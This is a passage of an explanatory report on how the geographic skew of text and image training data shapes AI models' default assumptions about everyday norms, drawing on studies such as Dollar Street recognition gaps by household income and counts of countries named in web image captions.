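# How the geography of pretraining data shapes whose everyday norms AI models learn

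## How training data gives a model its everyday norms

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web. A vision-language model learns in a similar way from images paired with text. This material comes disproportionately from a few rich, largely English-speaking countries. A model may therefore treat those countries' customs as the default for when to eat dinner, how to greet an older relative or which number to call in an emergency.

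Some researchers count what the training data contains, while others question finished models and compare the answers with what people in different countries do. Connecting the two kinds of findings is hard because a model goes through further training before the public uses it, and a skewed answer may come from that later stage or from the way a company built its product.

### Pretraining and post-training

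Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers a corpus, meaning a collection of text or captioned images, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word at each point in each document. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Over many adjustments, the probabilities move toward the frequencies in the corpus. If "dinner is at" is followed by "seven" three times as often as by "ten", a model that has learned no subtler pattern will make "seven" about three times as probable.

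*The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), points out that continuing a worked multiplication requires knowing how to multiply, and that continuing a story requires some understanding of what its characters believe and want. By the same reasoning, predicting what a dinner guest does on the doorstep requires knowing what guests do in the country where the story seems to be set.

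Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but has not been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting it to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines a character the base model could already write, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, habits from pretraining should survive unless something in post-training counteracts them.

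How often training text mentions a country can affect a model's answers about it. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked whichever country the text had mentioned more often. Later, they favoured either the first or the last country in the question. They reached the right answer only when the researchers added enough sentences that made the comparison correctly; 0.1% of the training text was enough, but 0.01% was not. Evening out the number of mentions per country weakened the early habit, which is evidence that the uneven counts helped cause it. Counts are also very uneven in real corpora. In the one used to train the open OLMo-2 models, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg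 6.8 million. Those much larger models went through the same phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared in every case.

However, a country's size is a fact that a model can learn from enough relevant text. Whether a guest should take off her shoes depends on where she is, so the question has no right answer unless the place is specified.

### Norms, defaults and kinds of failure

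An everyday norm is a shared expectation about ordinary conduct. Some norms exist in words, as laws and proverbs do, but others barely do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people find hard to state and may show with a gesture instead. A program that learns from text is at an obvious disadvantage in learning such norms.

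A model's default is the answer it gives or the assumption it makes when the prompt, the text a user types in, names no country, culture or religion, and a conditioned answer is the one it gives when the prompt names one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the colour of most Japanese pumpkins. They also compared questions in a local language with English questions that included a line such as "I live in Turkey". The English questions with the explicit line usually did better, by more than 10 percentage points.

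So a wrong answer can have different causes. The model may not know the norm, in which case it answers wrongly even when the prompt names the country. *NaijaFacts* (2026) illustrates this with facts rather than norms. Models correctly answered about half of its questions on the United States and Britain, but scored 30 points lower on Nigeria. All of these questions were in English, so language cannot have been the obstacle.

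Or the model may know the norm but not assume it, as with the pumpkins. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking 32 models 44 questions, such as when the tax year ends, in 12 languages without naming a country. Outside English, the American answer appeared in 50% of outputs, although it matches the correct local answer only 26% of the time. The 50% includes outputs that listed several answers, and models more often added the American answer to a correct local one than replaced the local one with it.

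A vision-language model can also fail earlier, by misidentifying an object or place. If it mistakes a charcoal stove for a flowerpot, it won't use whatever it has learned about cooking customs.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model lacks knowledge of a society's norms or has that knowledge and doesn't use it. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, leave open which of the two explains their results from 90 societies. Different measures of what a model knows can also disagree. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a named country, and also had them write out how opinion in that country divides. The answer a model was most likely to give differed from the one it reported as most common on 37% of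 the questions, averaged over three models.

### How a corpus becomes a default

A little probability shows how a default could arise. Suppose that a model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus and that the prompt names no country. Then

P(answer) = the sum over countries of (country's share of the relevant text) × P(answer | country)

where P(answer | country) is how often the text from that country gives the answer. The default is a weighted average of national norms, and the weights depend on who wrote about the subject, not on how many people live where.

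Here is an example with invented numbers. Three countries supply all the text about wearing shoes indoors.

| Country | Share of the text | Share of the population | Part of its text in which "shoes off" is the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 45% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 45% | 90% |

Weighted by text, the probability of "shoes off" is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 41%. Weighted by population, it is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.90, or 83%. A model that always gives the more likely answer will therefore recommend keeping shoes on, whereas with population weights it would recommend taking them off. With these national norms, the recommendation switches when country A's share of the text passes four sevenths, about 57%, so a change of a point or two around that threshold can reverse the advice for everybody. The model has still learned country B's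 norm, and it gives "shoes off" a probability of 90% when the prompt names B.

A model that drew its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would still answer "shoes off" 41% of the time. How often a minority view appears therefore depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, and Liu and colleagues found them very concentrated. On a measure of spread where higher means more evenly divided, human opinion in the survey scored 0.77, while the models' answer probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51. All three models had been through post-training, so the concentration may not come from pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models often have well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, and that post-training can make this calibration worse.

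The formula is an idealisation, and different studies support different parts of it. The closest evidence for the weights comes from Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023). *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* took the probabilities that ten models gave to 127 countries after "I live in" and its variants, and scored how badly the models under-predicted some of them. A score of zero means that no country falls short by a factor of three or more. The model GPT-NeoX scored 0.46 when compared with the number of English speakers in each country, but only 0.08 when compared with how often its training corpus mentions each country. The corpus itself also scored 0.46 against the same population figures, so the model had more or less reproduced the corpus's geography. Schwöbel and colleagues call this a correlation, since they did not retrain a model on different text.

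The other assumption is that a model divides its probability between rival answers in the same proportions as the corpus, with no added bias toward any of them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a similar idea with small models and mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule, the correct answer received about half the probability (48.8% in the largest model of the main experiment). When the errors were random, it received 59%. The pattern has exceptions, since one consistent wrong rule of a different design received less probability than the correct answer. Still, rival customs are much more like consistent rules than random errors. People in country A who keep their shoes on are following a consistent habit, and nothing in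 the training objective would obviously filter it out.

What a model says about one country depends partly on text about other countries. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) found that foods and clothes from often-mentioned cultures appeared in models' answers about cultures mentioned less often.

Post-training also affects whose norms a model reflects, and not always toward balance. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the American answer appeared more often in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. They attribute this to the trained versions listing more possibilities per question, which tend to include the United States. Listing more possibilities also made the models somewhat fairer between countries that share a language.

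Users' questions usually contain some clue to where they are. The model then weights each country by P(country | prompt), the probability of that country given everything in the prompt, instead of by its share of the text. Naming a country pushes that country's weight close to 100%, but a smaller clue can also have a large effect. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single culture-specific word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, in front of their questions, the gap between default and conditioned answers shrank greatly.

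### What people leave unwritten

The formula counts what people write, which is a poor record of what they do. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this discrepancy reporting bias and measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million, and "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by fifteen to one. Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers try to be as informative as the occasion needs and no more, so they seldom mention obvious facts, such as that a man has two legs.

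Norms are especially prone to this. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) observes that common sense often goes unspoken because each party assumes the other shares it. Where everyone takes off their shoes, a resident has little reason to write about it, while a foreign visitor who kept theirs on may well write about the mistake. This affects both parts of the formula, because the country supplies less text on the subject than its total output would suggest, and that text leans toward the exceptions. In the invented example, if writers in B and C mentioned shoes half as often, their joint share of the text would fall from 30% to about 18%, and "shoes off" from 41% to 32%, with no change in anyone's behaviour.

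Gordon and Van Durme note that sentences can imply expectations without stating them. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a story about a grandmother's horror at shoes on the carpet implies a norm against wearing shoes indoors. Large models seem able to use some of this evidence. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models overcome certain types of reporting bias.

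Training on images helps less than one might hope, because captions also leave out the obvious. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge web collection, describe where things are in relation to each other. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not give models the missing skills with position, time, counting and negation, but asking annotators to write down what they would normally omit did help. The study did not cover customs, but people leave those out for the same reason, which suggests that more ordinary web data from an under-represented country would only partly fill the gap.

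### Guessing where data comes from

Applying the formula to a real corpus requires knowing each country's share, but web pages seldom carry a reliable label of origin. Researchers instead rely on geographic proxies, which are observable signs of where a page is hosted, who wrote it, or what place it is about. A travel guide to Japan written by an American and hosted on a German server would be assigned to a different country under each type of proxy.

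- Server location, which auditors of the web corpus C4 used, shows where a site rents its computers. A newspaper in Lagos may keep its pages in Virginia.
- Language narrows the field, often not by much. French, as Mor-Lan and colleagues point out, is an official language in 29 countries, from Switzerland to Haiti.
- The web domain fails for addresses ending in .com, which anyone can register, and misleads for some national endings: companies everywhere buy .ai, which belongs to Anguilla.
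- Place names reveal what a text mentions and not who wrote it, and people writing for neighbours have little need to name their own country.
- Authors' self-descriptions come only from those who choose to give one, and they may name a birthplace, a current home or the location of a head office.
- Visits to homes, where a photographer records what a household owns, leave little doubt about the country. They cost so much that a few families, all willing to let a stranger in, end up standing for millions.

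## Recognising household objects in rich and poor homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs from home visits of this kind, made to show how people live at different incomes. AI researchers began using it as a test because every photograph is labelled with the household's country and income.

### How photographers built Dollar Street

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, sent professional and volunteer photographers into homes with the same long list of things to photograph, such as the toothbrush, the stove, the bed and the favourite shoes. Each visit took up to a day and covered up to 289 topics. Families signed a consent form and received no money, because Gapminder did not want photographers to pay for access, but a photographer could leave a family portrait or a toy for the children. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that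 most AI researchers now use. It has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, including homes with no internet access, whose contents would otherwise be unlikely to reach the web.

The "income" attached to each photograph is an estimate of consumption. It is based on what the family reports earning and using, including food it grows for itself. Gapminder divides the total by the number of "adult equivalents" in the home, counting a child as less than one adult, then adjusts for local prices and converts the result to US dollars. The figures range from $27 to $19,671 a month.

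Dollar Street covers 404 homes in 63 countries, an average of about six per country. It has 4,704 images from India, 45 from Canada and none from Australia. It can therefore show that a model does worse on poor homes in general, but it is a weak basis for statements about any one country.

### The 2019 test

DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook ran the first large test on these photographs in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They used an earlier release covering 264 homes in 54 countries and dropped abstract topics such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 images of 117 kinds of thing. They tested the February 2019 versions of five commercial recognition services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM), plus a research network trained on a public collection from the Chinese company Tencent. Human annotators judged whether any of each system's top five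 guesses matched Dollar Street's label.

All six systems recognised objects more accurately in photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. One photograph shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. Every system mistook the soap for food, with guesses that included cheese, bread and burger.

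The gap was much wider than average for some classes. DeVries and colleagues list 20 classes in which the richest and poorest income brackets differ by more than 20 percentage points. The list starts with living rooms, beds, guest beds, bathrooms and kitchens, and also includes stoves and refrigerators.

Accuracy still rose with income when the researchers repeated the analysis on only the 2,221 photographs from India. Poor homes are mostly in poor countries, but this result shows that country can't be the whole explanation for the difference in accuracy. Location within India could still matter, because poorer households may live disproportionately in certain regions or in villages, and the analysis did not separate these out.

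DeVries and colleagues think the main reason is that things with the same name look different in different homes and appear in different surroundings, as with a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. Another of their photographs, of soap in a British home, illustrates how much surroundings can matter. Only two of the six systems suggested a soap dispenser, and the other four named something else to do with a bathroom, such as a sink, a tap or a toilet.

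The researchers also suggest that the use of English in building image collections may contribute to the accuracy gap. Developers typically started from a list of English nouns and searched sites such as Flickr for photographs tagged with those words, so they would miss a photograph tagged only in Hindi. The researchers found that the top Flickr results for "wedding" and "spices" looked different when they searched in Hindi, but they offered these searches as illustrations and did not measure how much of the gap the choice of language explains.

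Dollar Street's labels cause a further difficulty because some describe how a household uses an object rather than what the object is. In a poor home, a pot for keeping things cool may be labelled "refrigerator". Where people clean their teeth with their fingers, a picture of a hand may be labelled "toothbrush". A system that answers "pot" or "hand" has recognised the object correctly but is marked wrong. The annotators who judged the answers all lived in the United States, though DeVries and colleagues thought this made very little difference.

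### Whose photographs the systems learned from

Two years earlier, in *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) had raised the concern that training photographs come from the wrong places. They examined two collections commonly used to train image classifiers. ImageNet held about 14 million web photographs and Open Images about 9 million. They used web-address information and surrounding text to estimate which country each photograph came from.

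More than 32% of the Open Images photographs that researchers could locate came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. The American share of ImageNet was around 45%. China and India, the world's two most populous countries, each supplied between 1% and about 2% of either collection. These percentages are approximate because the researchers could locate only about 2 million of the Open Images photographs and a smaller proportion of ImageNet's, and photographs with location clues may not be typical. DeVries and colleagues later mapped both collections, and a third called COCO, using Flickr's location data. They also found Africa, India, China and South-East Asia badly under-represented.

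Counts like these can't establish that missing photographs cause the errors, but an experiment by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues comes closer. They tested seven networks trained on ImageNet on the Dollar Street classes that ImageNet also covers, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. Average accuracy was 18.0% for the poorest quarter of images, 34.1% and 44.7% for the middle two quarters, and 57.4% for the richest. They then trained one of the networks further on Dollar Street photographs and tested it on photographs from families not included in that training. Its accuracy averaged 75.0% and was about the same across the four income groups.

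The network could recognise objects in poor homes once it had examples. But the extra training would also have taught it Dollar Street's labelling habits, such as calling a cooling pot a "refrigerator", so part of the improvement probably comes from learning the test's labels rather than from better recognition.

### What makes the photographs hard

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) investigated which visual differences go with mistakes. For each class they chose three prototype images, usually the ones a standard network had classified correctly with the greatest confidence. Ten annotators in South-East Asia compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with the prototypes and ticked which of 16 factors set each image apart, such as pose, background, colour, texture, lighting, or another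 object blocking the view. They ticked 3.2 factors per image on average.

Pose, background and pattern were the most common differences at every income level. Texture varied most with income, with annotators ticking it for 10.2% of images from low-income, 4.2% from middle-income and 2.0% from high-income homes.

To connect the factors with mistakes, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = (P(factor | error) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

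Here P(factor) is the share of all images for which annotators ticked that factor, and P(factor | error) is the same share among the images a model misclassified. If these shares are 5% and 10%, the factor's error ratio is 1, while a factor unrelated to mistakes has an error ratio of 0.

The main model tested was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to judge how well a caption fits a picture. Its accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes. Across all its mistakes, texture had an error ratio of 0.88, a blocked view 0.76 and small size 0.73. In low-income homes, the ratio for texture reached 1.7, and dark lighting was also among the factors most associated with errors. Networks with quite different designs, some trained on up to a billion images, showed similar weaknesses.

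These are associations, and some of them result from the method. A network's confidence determined the prototypes, so an image that differs from them is also likely to differ from the images that similar networks classify easily. Texture can't explain most of the failures in poor homes. Annotators marked it for only a tenth of those images, and even with a ratio of 1.7 it would be present in at most about 28% of the errors. There is some evidence that texture causes errors where it does occur, because a network trained to rely less on it got 29.3% of the texture-marked images from low-income homes right, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network.

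Gustafson and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. The number of training photographs per class in the version of ImageNet they used was only weakly correlated with it, below 0.25 for every network. A shortage of sofa pictures therefore doesn't explain why models fail on sofas. The researchers did not count how many of those pictures came from each country, which is what the geographical explanation depends on.

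The annotators disagreed with Dollar Street's label for 2,476 images, or 18.1%. To check whether unfamiliarity with local usage explained this, the researchers showed these images to a second, international group. People from the same region as the photograph rejected the label about as often (49.1% of the time) as people from other regions (46.8%). Toilet paper, refrigerators, toothbrushes and sofas drew the most objections. For sofas in Africa, texture had an error ratio of 7.2, the highest figure the researchers highlight for any class there. This may be partly because some of the objects photographed are not sofas, even by local standards.

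### Kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms

Whole rooms were among the worst-recognised classes in the 2019 test. They avoid some of the labelling problems, because a room used for cooking is a kitchen whatever objects are in it. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,200 Dollar Street photographs of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, none with people in them. The study first tested six older networks trained on Places, a database of scene photographs. The first guess of one of these networks was correct for 55% of Places' own test images, but only 33% of the Dollar Street rooms.

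The networks chose from a fixed list of scene names. For 27% of the images, their top five guesses included at least one of nine labels that the researchers considered offensive for a home, such as "slum", "jail cell" and "burial chamber". The lower the family's income, the more often this happened.

Greene and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI chat model that accepts images and writes free-form answers. It named 43% of rooms correctly in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. It named 56% correctly in medium-scoring countries, 79% in high-scoring ones and 91% in those with very high scores. Offensive answers made up 3% of the total in the lowest group and none in the highest, while vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling" made up 37% and 5%. If the graders counted vague answers as wrong, these could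 account for around two thirds of the accuracy gap. The researchers could not tell whether the vague answers reflected low confidence or training by OpenAI to avoid giving offence. If OpenAI's training was the cause, some of the gap comes from post-training rather than from the photographs in the corpus.

Once the researchers accounted for family income, the country's level of development no longer made a statistically significant difference to GPT-4V's accuracy. This agrees with the India-only result, as does a second test on about 1,000 photographs from the rental site Airbnb, where owners are trying to attract paying guests. GPT-4V scored 79% on photographs from the least developed countries and 82% on those from the most developed, a difference that could easily be chance. On Airbnb photographs from within the United States, it scored 80% in poorer counties and 91% in richer ones. The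 results suggest that GPT-4V had more trouble with visibly poor rooms than with foreign ones.

### GeoDE, a crowdsourced alternative

Sending photographers to hundreds of homes is slow and yields a small dataset. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, instead paid people to photograph things around them. They gathered 61,940 images from more than 4,500 contributors through Appen, a company that supplies online workers, at $1.08 per image. The images cover 40 kinds of object and are spread roughly evenly over six regions: Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, South-East Asia and West Asia. The instructions asked for new, well-lit photographs, with a single object filling at least a quarter of the frame and nothing in front of it. These rules remove several of the difficulties that Gustafson and colleagues associated with mistakes.

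The definitions also excluded some objects. Contributors at first sent in too few photos of stoves, so the researchers clarified that a stove was any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. This presumably brought in enough photos, but it left out the charcoal and wood fires that distinguish the poorest homes in Dollar Street.

CLIP was most accurate on GeoDE's European images (85.8%) and least accurate on its African ones (78.7%). A network trained on ImageNet had a gap of about the same size. Accuracy varied far more for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia.

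| Test | Model | Lowest-scoring group | Highest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects, by household income (Gaviria Rojas and colleagues) | Average of seven ImageNet networks | 18.0% (poorest quarter) | 57.4% (richest quarter) |
| Dollar Street rooms, by national development (Greene and colleagues) | GPT-4V | 43% (low) | 91% (very high) |
| Airbnb rooms, by national development (Greene and colleagues) | GPT-4V | 79% (low) | 82% (very high) |
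| GeoDE objects, by region (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | CLIP | 78.7% (Africa) | 85.8% (Europe) |

The scoring rules differ from row to row, so the exact sizes of the gaps are not comparable, but the two large gaps are both on Dollar Street. GeoDE's African images come mainly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and from people who have a suitable phone and do paid work online. GeoDE compares regions, and most of its contributors probably have incomes well above the bottom of Dollar Street's range.

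Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced about three quarters of a set of ImageNet training images with the same number of GeoDE images. Average accuracy on 13 classes of Dollar Street objects rose from 60% to 69%, but accuracy on stoves fell from 89% to 85%. A fall would be expected if the new training images showed only modern stoves, though one class in one experiment is weak evidence.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

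The scores so far all come from models that developers have since replaced. The most informative recent results are in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, in which Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) re-examined Dollar Street's labels. They used AI models to caption each photograph and name the object that served the stated purpose, then corrected 1,458 of the names by hand. A "toothpaste" photograph from one home in Malawi, for example, showed charcoal. On average, 38.25% of the images under a given topic showed something other than what the topic named. A model also compared the objects with the topics, so that figure will include some of the models' own mistakes about poor homes.

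They then tested whether describing an object's use would narrow the income gap. For a topic with 100 photographs, for example, they had CLIP pick the 100 images in the whole collection that best fitted a description, and counted how many were correct. Replacing names such as "stove" with descriptions of what the object does shrank the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a Google model from 2025. So the newer model did have a gap, and the names accounted for a good part of it. The descriptions also found fewer correct images overall, often because they were too loose. When asked for an object that cleans dishes, for example, CLIP returned pictures of dishes. Using the name and the description together worked better, with clear gains for poorer homes and slight losses for richer ones.

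General improvements in image models don't seem to remove the gap. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well image models will perform on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images. Models that scored well on its measure were more accurate at every income level, but the gain was larger for higher-income homes. The sample covered incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest households, where earlier models did worst. Dollar Street and GeoDE are still in regular use, and *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports results on both.

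Nobody appears to have published scores by income for the leading chat models of 2026. These models may well do much better than GPT-4V did on the same rooms, but it is unknown whether they do equally well on rooms from rich and poor homes.

### From stoves to norms

These results are some evidence of whose way of life a model has learned as the norm. If a model fails to recognise a charcoal stove, that suggests its training data included few pictures of such stoves paired with the word "stove". The improvement after further training on Dollar Street supports this explanation.

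A model that recognises household objects less accurately in poor homes hasn't necessarily learned a rich country's customs. Much of what a vision-language model can tell a user about customs may come from text, and it could have been trained on a great deal of writing about charcoal cooking without learning to connect any of it to a picture. A model could equally recognise every stove in Dollar Street and still answer as though everybody eats dinner at seven.

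Income is also a weak proxy for culture. A rich and a poor family in the same Indian town may greet their elders the same way and keep the same festivals, but cook on gas and charcoal respectively. Many poor households would presumably buy a gas stove if they could afford one, so a charcoal stove reflects budget at least as much as custom. Income mattered within a single country in the India-only analysis and apart from country in the GPT-4V results, which makes the recognition gap less useful as a measure of cultural distance.

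Retrieval experiments come closer to showing what a model assumes by default. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) tested how well a multilingual model found Dollar Street images matching prompts such as "This is a photo of cutlery", then added a country's name. Adding the names of poor countries raised the share of correct images it found from the poorest homes by 9.7 percentage points, to 31.2%, and lowered the share from the richest homes by 22.5 points, to 21.9%. The model had evidently learned something about how cutlery looks in poor homes but did not assume it by default. This default concerns how cutlery looks, not how anyone should use it. When the prompt was translated into a local language, the model found fewer of the correct images from poorer homes than it did with the English prompt for 35 of 39 countries.

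Greene and colleagues also measured how closely CLIP associated photographs of homes with 20 positive words, such as "joy" and "freedom", and 20 negative ones, such as "sickness" and "grief". CLIP associated photographs from richer families more closely with the positive words. The differences were small, and an association between poverty and sickness may reflect what people write about poverty more than any view of how a home should be.

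Wedding clothes have more to do with custom than any other object or scene in these studies. Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the men "chain mail", a kind of armour, and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment". The clothes reflect tradition rather than poverty, so these errors are stronger evidence of a cultural gap than errors with stoves. However, the classifier could only choose among labels. Its errors show that it had not learned to connect the clothes with weddings, but they don't show that a model with the same gap would advise an Indian groom to wear a suit.

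## Which countries the images in web datasets show

Shankar and colleagues could locate only some of the photographs in ImageNet and Open Images. Newer models learn from far larger collections of captioned web images, which rarely have reliable location data. Some captions name a place, and Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used these in *Where Do Images Come From?* to estimate how often each country appears.

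The researchers studied three datasets that developers commonly use for training. Re-LAION2B-en is the English part of a cleaned-up version of LAION. Both it and DataComp1B come from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Google gathered the third, Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M), with its own crawlers.

### From a caption to a country

The researchers first chose words for 20 things that exist almost everywhere, such as houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses. They avoided broad categories such as food and festivals, which differ in kind between cultures. From each collection, they took up to a million English captions containing each word.

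Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked out any place name in each caption. A program looked the name up in GeoNames, a large gazetteer, and retrieved the ten closest entries with their countries. Given these entries and the caption, Gemini chose a country or none. The caption helps because place names are ambiguous. Cambridge could be in Britain or the United States, and "buffalo" could mean a city or an animal.

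Finally, the researchers discarded images that did not show the thing the word named, since a caption containing "house" may belong to a picture of the people inside one. Three crowd workers judged each of about 600 images per word, and the researchers trained a classifier on the majority judgments. The classifier scored 0.88 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training.

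The researchers checked the country labels by measuring precision (the share of assigned countries that were right) and recall (the share of countries in the captions that the method found). On 5,000 LAION captions that they had labelled by hand, precision was 0.91 and recall 0.93. Both were also above 0.9 on about 57,000 captions with place names swapped in from GeoNames, although the method has an advantage there because it uses the same gazetteer. The most useful test used 1,665 Wikipedia sentences that mention cities in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Yemen. If Gemini had missed African towns more often than English ones, the count would have understated the share of African images. Precision on these sentences was 0.95 and recall 0.91.

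### The countries that English captions name

The United States, Britain and Canada account for 48.0% of English captions that name a place, averaged over the 20 things and three collections. African countries account for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and South America about a twentieth. In Re-LAION, 15 countries account for 77.2% of these captions, and 12 of them are also in the top 15 of the other two collections.

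Countries with a larger GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, tend to appear more often, with an average correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but a country can have a large GDP because it has many people or because its people are rich. In Re-LAION, a country's appearances had a correlation of only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population. Total GDP therefore predicts how often a country appears much better than GDP per person or population does.

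An independent count also found that countries with larger economies tend to be mentioned more often. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched the captions and accompanying text of five image collections, including DataComp1B and CC12M, for about 3,400 names of countries, nationalities and cities. The average rank correlation between a country's mentions and its GDP was 0.78. On its own, a country's share of GDP accounted for 61% of the variation in how often it was mentioned, compared with 35% for tourist arrivals, 25% for population and 21% for GDP per person.

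The pattern also depends on what the picture shows. Houses are the only subject in Re-LAION for which a country's image count correlates only weakly with its GDP (0.28). Britain has the most house images, and Europe supplies 60.8% of the house captions that name a place, against 22.0% for North America. Property advertising may be the reason. One sample caption advertises a four-bedroom detached house for sale in Rochester, and estate agents who name the town in every online listing would raise Britain's count.

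The United States has the largest share of flag images, and North America as a whole has 47.5%. Africa (6.4%) and South America (4.1%) nevertheless have larger shares of flags than of any other item on the list. This would be expected if flag captions usually name the country. The shares are weak evidence about photography in those continents, because a graphic designer can draw a Kenyan flag anywhere.

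For eight of the things, Basu and colleagues also compared each country's share of the captions with its share of the real things. They called a country under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real share. For houses, which they measured by the number of households, 47.5% of countries were under-represented and 14.5% over-represented. Some of the other measures are rough, such as average elevation for mountains and exports for jewellery.

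### Captions in Spanish, Hindi, Greek and Japanese

The researchers translated Re-LAION captions in four other languages into English and applied the same method. The table gives each continent's percentage of the captions that name a place.

| Continent | English | Spanish | Hindi | Greek | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
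| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 3.0 | 47.4 | 10.3 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 70.4 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Captions in each language mostly name places where people speak that language. The Hindi column uses only five of the 20 things because the others had too few captions. Africa's share is no more than 3.8% in any column, so adding all four languages to an English collection would barely improve its coverage of Africa.

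Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar shift in images from Wikipedia. The American share was 20.0% in English and 8.5% in an even mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the mixture.

### Country names in LAION-400M

A simpler count gives a different ranking. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) searched all the captions in an earlier LAION collection for country names and matching adjectives, such as "France" and "French". China came first with 1,779,961 images, followed by France, the United States and India. Britain was 11th.

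This search ignored cities, so a caption that mentions only Rochester or Chicago counted for no country. That probably explains much of Britain's fall. Adjectives can also mislead, because images captioned "French doors" or "French bulldog" seldom show France. Repeated content can skew simple searches too. In Nayeem and Rafiei's count of CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States, and they suspect that repetition may be responsible.

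Girrbach and colleagues also used software to detect people in the images. Only 24% of the images with "China" in the caption showed a person, compared with 36% for the United States and 38% for India. Among images with people, the United States moves up to first place and China drops to fourth. The researchers don't explain the low figure for China, but product photographs and pictures of porcelain ("china") may partly account for it. Whatever the reason, a model has fewer chances to learn how people in China dress, eat or greet each other than the total number of images suggests.

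### Number and variety

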